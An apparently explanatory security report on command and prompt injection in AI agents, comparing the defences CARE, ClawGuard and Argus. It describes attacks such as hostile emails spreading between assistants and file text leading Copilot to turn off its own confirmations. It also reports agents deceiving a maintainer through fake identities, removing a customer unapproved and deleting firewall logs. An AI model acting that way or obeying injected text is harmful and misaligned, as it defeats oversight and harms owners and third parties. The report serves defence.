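Running code is usually an agent's most dangerous ability because it can include the others. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, tested an OpenClaw agent that could read and send email and manage a cryptocurrency wallet. Both functions were available as command-line programs that the agent's shell tool could start. An attacker who could run commands there could send an email or move money without going through the model.

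Theft of secrets is well documented. Sysdig observed it on its Langflow decoys, and CISA's listings show that attackers have also exploited Langflow flaws on real systems.

There is less evidence of attackers moving from an agent to other machines. In IBM's second test, on a platform for building agents, the container held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and allowed unrestricted outgoing connections. These could have helped an attacker reach other machines, but the testers don't report reaching any. They also found files left over from earlier sessions, which could have exposed one customer's data to another.

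*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers found a weakness in Google's AI platform that could let one compromised agent take over every other agent in its project. This finding is not evidence of an attack. Hossain and colleagues blame weak isolation between an agent's parts for this kind of spread.

### What an attacker can do through email

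People use email to prove who they are. An agent with access to its owner's mailbox can expose the owner to three kinds of harm.

An attacker who hijacks an email agent can impersonate its owner using only the agent's permission to send messages. A request for money or a document is more convincing when it comes from a colleague's real address, and checking the sender's address doesn't help. If the agent can also read old messages, the attacker can refer to real projects and copy the owner's style.

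Many services let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so someone who can read a mailbox can often get into accounts that the owner never connected to the agent. An owner who withheld a bank password from the agent may still have given it access to the mailbox that receives the reset link. Banks and other careful services limit this risk by asking for a second proof of identity.

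A hostile email could mislead one assistant into sending the same text to everyone in its owner's address book, and the attack could spread if those contacts' assistants read the messages. If the text worked on one assistant in twenty, which is roughly how often GPT-5 failed in the tests by Hofer and colleagues, each compromised assistant would have to reach more than twenty others, on average, for the number of victims to grow. Most people probably don't have that many contacts whose assistants read email and send it without approval. If the assistants used a weaker model, the attack could spread with far fewer contacts.

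*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) reports that attackers have started aiming phishing emails at AI assistants instead of their owners. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers a report that found agents to be as naive as people. Both articles concern misled models, not command injection.

Agents sometimes contact people in ways nobody asked for, even without an attacker. Alspach (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Although the agent apparently chose this method itself, the case shows that an agent with ordinary internet access can deceive real people.

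The evidence above does not include a public case of an attacker using command injection in an agent to impersonate its owner by email, reset the owner's passwords or spread to the owner's contacts. All three are possible, though the first two would take little more than what criminals already do with stolen mailboxes.

### What an attacker can do through outside services

Harm to published code is the best-documented example, because of the unauthorised Cline release. It isn't certain, though, that the thief got the publishing token through the triage agent.

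The evidence that agents can change other people's records comes from a case that involved no attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while doing what its user had asked. The user hadn't approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it. An attacker who controlled such an agent could presumably do the same on purpose, harming someone who had never used an agent.

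Unauthorised purchases and payments are mostly hypothetical so far. The purchasing agent that approves an attacker's payments is an invented example, and the wallet in *LivePI* was part of a test. However, some people's agents do have access to real money, and a cryptocurrency transfer normally can't be reversed. A card payment is less of a worry because the bank may refund it.

The harm often depends more on whether someone can undo an action than on which service it involves. A maintainer can restore deleted code from an earlier version, but can't recall a private message or remove a package from machines that have already installed it.

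### The same flaw in three programs

Suppose three programs contain the same mistake. Each downloads a file at its user's request and puts the file's name into a shell command without escaping it, so a stranger who names the file can run a command. The first program converts images in an isolated container and has no credentials. The second is a coding agent with a developer's access to GitHub. The third is a personal assistant set up like the one in *LivePI*, with a shell, web access, email, three chat services and a wallet.

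| Within reach | Image converter | Coding agent | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The images it is converting | The project's code and anything else on the same machine | The owner's documents, photos and downloads |
| Credentials | None | A GitHub token, a key for the AI model, perhaps cloud or publishing keys | Email and chat logins, a key for the AI model, access to the wallet |
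| Outside services | None | Repositories, automated jobs, perhaps a package registry | Mailbox, chat groups, wallet, and accounts that the mailbox can reset |
| Other people | Anyone whose images are in the container | Colleagues and users of the software | Contacts and members of the chat groups |
| What can remain after a restart | Altered images | Changed code and published releases | Altered memory, scheduled tasks and settings, and messages already sent |

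The programmer's mistake and its fix are the same in all three cases, and only what an attacker can reach through the software differs. The converter's owner can delete the container, start a new one and check the images. The coding agent's owner has to replace keys and examine every recent change to the code. The personal assistant's owner may have to contact dozens of people and still not know which messages the attacker read.

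The personal assistant isn't necessarily the most dangerous, even though it has the longest list. It mainly exposes one person and the people they know, while a coding agent that can publish a popular package could expose thousands of strangers. The converter could do much more harm than the first column shows if a company ran it on a server that stored every customer's photographs, or if somebody installed it under their normal account on a laptop.

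### What the severity score captures

A CVSS score reflects some of this difference, but not much. Under CVSS 3.1, each answer about a flaw has a number attached, and a formula combines them. Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network (0.85), without special difficulty (0.77) and without logging in (0.85), but only if a user does something (0.62). Its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high (0.56 each). The formulas that FIRST publishes give these intermediate results:

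```
Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.9148
Exploitability   = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62        = 2.835
```

The next step depends on scope. Scope is unchanged if the flaw affects only things under the same security authority, meaning the system that decides who may use what. The image converter is an example, because its container is all the attacker gets:

```
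Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
Score  = 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, rounded up to 8.8
```

Scope is changed if the flaw also affects something under a different authority, such as a GitHub account or a mailbox. The formula then becomes:

```
Impact = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)^15 = 6.048
Score  = 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.835) = 9.594, rounded up to 9.6
```

The first score counts as high and the second, which the flaw in mcp-remote received, as critical.

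So the converter, which can reach a folder of images, could score 8.8, and the personal assistant, which can reach most of somebody's digital life, could score 9.6. The gap is small partly because each effect can only be rated none, low or high. Also, when scope changes, the analyst rates only the worst-affected component. An agent with access to one outside account can therefore get the same score as one with access to thirty.

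Even the 0.8 points depend on the analyst's judgement. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) tells analysts to count only consequences they are confident an attacker can achieve. In its example, a web server reveals an administrator's password to anyone who asks. Analysts score only the loss of confidentiality, giving 7.5, because they don't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. Someone scoring an agent framework has a similar problem, because the framework may have no credentials when people download it, and each developer adds different ones.

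CVSS has an optional environmental score for such local differences. A company can mark confidentiality as especially important on a particular system, and FIRST recommends doing so for any system that stores unencrypted login details. If scope is unchanged, doing this for an agent with the flaw above would still give a score of 8.8, because the formula caps the impact sub-score at 0.915 and the flaw is already at 0.9148. The environmental score is more useful for showing that a well-isolated agent is at less risk than the published score indicates.

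Version 4 of CVSS improves on this by rating the effects on the vulnerable system separately from those on other systems, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. But it still has only one set of ratings for all the other systems. To find out how bad a flaw would be in a given agent, the owner has to list what that agent can reach.

### Whether any server with credentials is as bad

A sceptic could argue that none of this is special to AI. Companies have long had servers that hold passwords, run unattended and act under trusted names. An attacker who takes over a build server, which turns source code into finished software, can publish malicious releases without any language model. By this argument, agents are another kind of privileged software, and the old lesson still applies that programs should have only the access they need.

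Command injection in agent software is mostly an ordinary security problem. Once a stranger can run shell commands on a machine, it hardly matters whether the machine also runs a model. The intruders on the Langflow decoys acted as they would on any web server. Eykholt and colleagues say that many agent flaws are not fundamentally new, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing security work because AI systems are IT systems.

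*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) goes too far in claiming that agents' high privileges make the impact of command injection flaws far greater than in ordinary applications. The claim is true if the ordinary application is a photo editor, but not if it is a server that manages every employee's login, which would be more valuable to an attacker than almost any personal assistant.

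Several of the differences between agents and build servers are matters of degree. Agents tend to have access to more unrelated services, since a useful assistant needs the calendar, mailbox and files together. Their owners also find it harder to limit permissions, because they don't know in advance what they will ask the agent to do. A build server does the same few jobs every day, and a specialist usually looks after it. OpenClaw may have similar power on the laptop of someone who has never managed a server.

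To misuse a build server's authority, an attacker normally needs a flaw in the software, a stolen credential or a careless configuration, and the owner can repair each of these. An agent seems different in kind in this respect, because what it reads can lead it to misuse its authority even when all its code works as intended. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. By contrast, Hardy's compiler at Tymshare could be redesigned so that each file came with the right authority.

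Eykholt and colleagues call an agent a "controllable insider threat". An ordinary application offers a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent can write and run new code in response to outside text. An agent may be more like an employee, who can also be fooled by a letter. But a company would rarely let a new employee read mail from strangers, run commands on its servers and approve payments, all unsupervised on their first day.

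This difference matters only when an attack goes through the model, as with Cline and CAI. The sceptic's argument still holds for flaws like the one in Codex.

### When a limited agent is no worse

By the same reasoning, an agent is about as safe as ordinary software when a stranger gains nothing by misleading it. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that achieves this: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the agent reads a stranger's text, it can then do only what the stranger could already do.

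An agent that summarises users' uploaded documents might run in an empty container, with no network access or stored credentials, and keep no data after each job. A hostile document could make the summary wrong, which might matter a great deal to someone relying on it, but the attacker couldn't use the agent to send a message or read another customer's files. Even with a command injection flaw, this agent would be in much the same position as the image converter.

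Limits on an agent have to apply to the whole program and the machine it runs on, not just to the tools available to the model. Cline's triage agent and the hotel finder built with Semantic Kernel both looked more limited than they were. To find out whether an agent is really limited, its owner should assume that a stranger can run commands in its process, and then check what that process can reach.

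## Which defences stop the injection and which limit the damage

Some defences keep untrusted text from becoming a command. Others restrict what a harmful command can reach, on the assumption that one will eventually run. An agent usually needs both, because fixing one line of code doesn't protect against the next mistake, and an attacker can still exploit a flaw inside a sandbox to harm whatever else is in there.

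Only developers can change how a framework starts programs to prevent injection, but anyone who installs an agent can limit the damage by choosing which accounts to connect.

### Starting programs without a shell

Passing a program its arguments as a list prevents command injection at that point in the code, whatever the model outputs. Developers can prevent SQL injection, in which outside text changes a database query, in a similar way by sending the query and the data separately. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, but only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Command injection could also become rare if agent frameworks made the safe method the easiest to use.

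Developers who remove the shell to prevent injection have to write their own code for jobs it would do, such as feeding one program's output into another, matching many files with one pattern and saving results to a file. This is little work in a program that only lists folders or copies attachments. But a coding agent would be much less useful without a shell, because its user can't say in advance which commands a task will need.

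The developer also has to check what happens to an argument after the first program receives it. Even if it was passed safely to that program, it can still reach a shell on another computer, as happened with OpenClaw's attachment flaw.

### Narrow tools and allowlists

Often the model's text doesn't need to reach a command at all. Suppose an agent looks after a small server and sometimes has to restart part of it. Instead of a shell tool, the developer can provide this:

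```
restart_service(name: "web" | "mail" | "backup")
```

The tool accepts only these three names, and the surrounding program maps each one to a fixed command. If the model writes anything else, the program rejects the call. Other inputs can have strict types, such as a date or a whole number from 1 to 100. AutoGen Studio's fix uses part of this idea, because the connection now carries an identifier instead of a command.

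A misled model could still restart the mail server at a bad moment, but it couldn't run a program chosen by a stranger. The agent also can't do anything the developer didn't foresee. If the owner adds a database to the server, somebody has to add a fourth name to the tool.

When an input has too many valid values to list, an allowlist can permit certain characters, programs or, as in Semantic Kernel's repaired search filter, kinds of code. A list that is too narrow blocks legitimate work, which tempts the owner to widen it, and one that is too broad permits dangerous options, as CAI's did. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an outdated allowlist can let an agent run commands beyond its intended privileges. This could happen if an update gave a permitted program a risky new option.

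### Filters that read the command

A filter lets the agent keep using a shell but tries to recognise harmful commands before they run. A 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI found that attackers could evade the filters of 10 of 11 open-source agents, because a filter may interpret a command differently from the shell (SC Media, *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents*, 2026).

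Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried to build a better filter in *CARE* (July 2026). CARE first rewrites each command in a standard form. It then scores the command on its structure, what it does, which files it touches and whether it matches any of 139 known dangerous patterns. It allows commands with low scores and blocks those with high scores. It also blocks doubtful commands when there is strong evidence against them, and leaves the rest to a language model.

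In the main test, CARE caught 167 of 220 dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 3 of 329 safe ones. It took 2.3 milliseconds per command on average, too short a delay to notice. The language model checked only 23 of the 549 commands.

These results would be less impressive in use, because most of an agent's commands are harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. CARE would catch about 76 of the dangerous commands but also block about 90 safe ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. On three other test sets, it blocked 8% to 13% of safe commands, which would mean roughly 800 to 1,300 false alarms in the same example.

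A stricter setting doesn't solve this. With the language model turned off and the threshold lowered, CARE caught 96.8% of the dangerous commands but blocked 23% of the safe ones.

CARE's judging model sometimes weakened the defence. The researchers had a language model write 600 commands in response to harmful requests and ran them in a sandbox. About 75% worked with no filter, 52.5% with the full version of CARE and 37.3% with CARE's fixed rules alone. The judging model had overruled some correct warnings, perhaps because it was the same model that wrote the commands.

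Like MS-Agent's filter, CARE does not receive the user's request. It also checks each command separately, so an attack made of several ordinary-looking steps may get through.

### Rules based on the user's request

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, April 2026) adds the missing context by having the agent's model turn the user's request into a list of permitted websites, folders and tools before the agent uses any tool. The user can correct this list. For a request to summarise three blog posts, the rules might permit the blog's address and one folder for the summary, and forbid shell commands. Fixed rules protect login keys and similar files whatever the task. ClawGuard checks each tool call against the rules and asks the user about any call they neither permit nor forbid. A hostile web page can't influence the rules, because they are set before the agent opens it.

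ClawGuard checks tool calls, so it would miss a command that faulty code starts without a tool call, as happened in mcp-remote. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file or contact another computer.

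The Argus defence also works out permissions from the user's request. The agent can read most files and work freely in its project folder. Argus pauses riskier operations, such as sending data or deleting an older file, to check them against the request. A separate language model judges the unclear ones. If Argus blocks an operation, it stops only the process responsible, so the agent can try another way to finish the task. After blocking ten operations, Argus ends the session.

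| | CARE | ClawGuard | Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Shell commands | Tool calls | Requests to the operating system |
| Test set | 549 commands | 1,734 attack scenarios on five models | 126 attack and 43 harmless scenarios on four models |
| Success rate | Caught 75.9% of dangerous commands | 87% to 94% of attacks failed on the three harder collections, over 99% on the other three | 74.1% of attacks failed on average |
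| False alarms | 0.9%, or 8% to 13% on other test sets | No rate given, but agents completed 12.6% fewer tasks with every approval refused | 0% to 27.9%, depending on the model |
| Delay | 2.3 milliseconds per command | No time given, about 5% more tokens | 21.2 milliseconds at startup |
| Adapting attackers | Not tested | Not tested | Six scenarios |

The percentages aren't comparable, because each team used its own attacks. ClawGuard's and Argus's also include attacks that the model refused by itself.

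ClawGuard made little difference to attacks hidden in web pages and files, because the models already resisted at least 92.8% of these. It helped more with hostile MCP tools and hostile skills. For skills, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded involved no forbidden tool call. For example, one skill for editing documents told the agent to remove paragraphs that mentioned climate or diversity, and the agent could do this with the access it needed for the user's task.

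The agent's own model writes ClawGuard's rules, so a weaker model gets weaker protection. In a test with suspicious skills from a public marketplace, ClawGuard raised the share of data theft attempts that failed from 41% to only 67% for the weakest model.

Argus worked best on the attacks closest to command injection. Without Argus, GPT-5.1 carried out every command planted in documentation, and with it, none. Argus was much weaker when the attack looked like normal work. Only 20% of attacks planted in search results failed when the same model used Argus.

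Across all nine groups of attacks, about 40% of attacks failed without Argus and 74% failed with it. Kashyap and colleagues report a smaller improvement of 28.6 percentage points, apparently because their undefended averages leave out one group. The startup delay doesn't measure how long an operation waits when the separate model has to judge it.

Telling the model to ignore instructions in tool results hardly helped. With this defence, 3.6% of attacks on GPT-5.1 failed, compared with 2.7% with no defence. Marking outside text with tags made no difference, although David C says such marking can make injection harder. GPT-5.1 was the most vulnerable of the four models, so these methods may work better on other models.

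### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can study a defence and keep changing the attack until it works. CARE's tests included 250 disguised commands, but the researchers made them with five fixed methods. ClawGuard's tests used attacks from published collections, which nobody had tailored to its rules.

Only Argus was tested against attacks designed to probe its own rules, and there were only six. With Claude Opus 4.7, three attacks succeeded without Argus and none with it. With GPT-5.1 and with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, three succeeded with or without Argus. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, two succeeded without Argus and three with it. Six attacks are too few to show that Argus makes anything worse, but the results give little reason to expect it to protect against a determined attacker.

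Another 15 scenarios tested attempts to turn Argus off, and none of the attempts succeeded with any of the models. Argus runs under a separate account that the agent can't control, and other defences would benefit from the same setup.

The choice of attacks can change a result completely. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every web and file attack in the ClawGuard study but fell for every attack planted in a web page in the Argus study. The Argus attacks looked like ordinary working instructions, and the study counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five attempts, which is closer to what a patient attacker would do. A defence's high success rate against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, and all three defences make more sense as an addition to repairing the code than as a replacement for it.

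### Sandboxes and separate accounts

A sandbox that holds only the files the agent needs limits the harm even from flaws that developers can't repair because nobody has found them yet.

A container's weakness is that the owner has to put something valuable inside it for the agent to do useful work. Codex's container held a GitHub token, which an attacker could steal without escaping the container. Containers also share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a command out. A virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer, isolates the agent better but uses more memory.

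Agents also need to be isolated from each other. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer support agent that uses another company's scheduling component. An attacker compromises the component, then moves from the support agent to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

An easier measure is to run the agent under its own user account, so that the operating system denies it access to the owner's documents and saved passwords. The agent can also have its own accounts with outside services. Akhond and colleagues quote an OpenClaw user who recommended a GitHub token that can only create pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody else has to accept. A hijacked agent could then propose malicious code but not add it to the project.

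Giving an agent its own account works better for coding agents than for personal assistants, which need their owners' mail and files. If the owner shares the whole mailbox with that account, having a separate account no longer protects the mail.

### Credentials and outgoing connections

A thief can do less with a stolen key if it expires after an hour and opens only one repository. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against keys that never change or that several agents share, because a thief can use them to impersonate a trusted agent. But as with Codex, a short lifetime doesn't stop a thief who acts quickly, and an attacker who still controls the agent can take the next key too.

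Permissions can also become outdated while an agent is running. In the customer support example, the system checked permissions only at startup, so the compromised component could keep using functions that should have required a new check each time. Checking every call takes slightly longer, but the delay matters far less than a fraudulent refund.

Limits on outgoing connections make it harder for an attacker to send stolen data out or download additional malware. The usual method is a firewall that permits only listed addresses. However, an attacker may be able to use a permitted address too. For example, an agent that can reach GitHub to save its owner's code can also reach an attacker's repository there.

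Argus deals with part of this problem by tracking which processes have handled sensitive files. Those processes can send data only to destinations that the user named or the separate model approves.

Strict limits are hardest to combine with web research, because a user can't name every useful site in advance. When Zhao and colleagues refused every request for approval, agents kept 94.9% of their usual success on programming tasks but only 78.5% on web tasks. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised a false alarm in all five harmless web scenarios.

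### Human approval

An approval request should show the full action, including the exact command with its arguments, the account it will use and any address it will contact. A summary written by the model is a poor substitute, because a misled model may describe a harmful command as routine. After a report that users couldn't easily check actions before they ran, OpenClaw's developers added a screen that lists pending actions and requires explicit approval.

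People who get too many approval requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If CARE asked a person to approve each command it flagged in the earlier example, 90 of the 166 requests would be for safe commands, and the person might soon approve everything.

Asking users for a few approvals can still be worthwhile. With up to three approvals per task, agents using ClawGuard completed 95.1% as many tasks as undefended agents, compared with 87.4% when the researchers refused every request. Zhao and colleagues didn't fully measure the burden on users, so the result doesn't show whether people would still read the approval requests after a month.

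The agent must also be unable to change the approval step. Kashyap and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, in which text in a file led the agent to turn off its own confirmation requests and then run the attacker's command.

One OpenClaw user wrote, "I ask it for confirmation before it makes any changes". If this is only an instruction to the model, a misled model can ignore it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a sounder arrangement, in which the model only proposes an action and the surrounding program decides whether to run it, refuse it or ask the user, then records the decision. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety, and the user can still make the wrong choice.

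### Logs

Logs can reveal an attack in time to stop it, but they don't block it themselves. David C recommends recording tool calls and possibly everything the model reads and writes. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt the agent. Alerts are of little use unless someone is available to act on them at any hour.

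An agent with enough access can destroy evidence of an attack. In another of the directorate's examples, a company lets an agent install updates on all its devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Logs are therefore safest on another machine, where the agent can add entries but not remove them.

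A complete log of a personal assistant's work contains private messages and perhaps passwords, so the owner has to protect it as carefully as the mailbox.

### Official advice and the safeguards users suggest

CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and their partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists isolation, continuous monitoring and human approval for high-impact actions among the agencies' other recommendations.

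David C, writing for the NCSC, puts more weight on ordinary code that limits what an agent can do than on attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. He advises buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. Akhond and colleagues cite it, together with a MITRE catalogue, for risks that ordinary lists of software flaws don't always capture well, such as tool misuse and memory poisoning. The OWASP list is most useful for checking which risks a set of defences has missed.

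The 543 safeguards that Akhond and colleagues collected come from 315 Reddit comments by OpenClaw users:

| Type of safeguard | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Limiting access and privileges | 27% |
| Isolation | 17% |
| Monitoring and logs | 14% |
| Care with skills and plugins | 12% |
| Protecting credentials | 10% |
| Human approval | 10% |
| Limiting network exposure | 10% |

The users and the agencies agree on most of this, and both emphasise limiting what the agent can access. The shares only measure how popular each idea was, since nobody tested whether the ideas work. Many of the suggestions are practical, though. Users recommended containers with read-only access to files, and one advised others to write their own skills instead of trusting any from the marketplace.

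The clearest difference is that the agencies question whether a task needs an agent. None of the users' seven groups covers this, which is unsurprising because the users have already installed one. The agencies would limit agents to low-risk tasks, which would rule out much of what people want from OpenClaw, such as handling their email. That advice is sensible for a company with customers' data to protect, but many individuals will ignore it, and the users' suggestions are more helpful to them.

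Most safeguards available to users limit the damage but don't remove the flaw. Users can't easily rewrite the code that starts a program, so they have to rely on developers to fix it.

### What to do after patching

After updating, an operator whose agent was exposed should work through these steps in order:

1. **Check that the fixed version is running.** An agent that started before the update may still be using the old code. Forgotten copies in containers or on other laptops need the update too.
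2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, the agent's memory and its settings before deleting or rebuilding anything.
3. **Work out the exposed period.** It starts when the vulnerable version or feature first came into use, which may be months before the advisory, and ends when the fixed version started running.
4. **Review that period.** Look on the machine for unexpected programs, connections and scheduled tasks, and for changes to the agent's instructions, memory or skills. Check the connected services as well, because someone with a stolen key can use it from elsewhere. Their records may show unfamiliar logins, sent messages, code changes or software releases.
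5. **Replace the credentials from a clean machine.** Include everything the agent's process could read, not just the accounts it was meant to use. Cancel the old keys and test that they no longer work, as Cline's maintainers now do. Also look for anything the intruder may have added, such as a new key or a rule that forwards email.

If the review finds signs of an attack, the operator should disconnect and rebuild the machine before giving the agent new credentials, because an intruder who still controlled the machine would get those too. The operator should restore the agent's memory only from a copy made before the exposed period, and warn anyone who may have received a message from the intruder.

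Deciding what to do is harder when the review finds nothing, because logs may be incomplete and an intruder may have deleted entries. If strangers could reach the agent over the internet, or attackers are known to have used the flaw, replacing every credential is worth an afternoon's work. If the flaw worked only with an unusual setting that the operator never used, checking that setting is enough.
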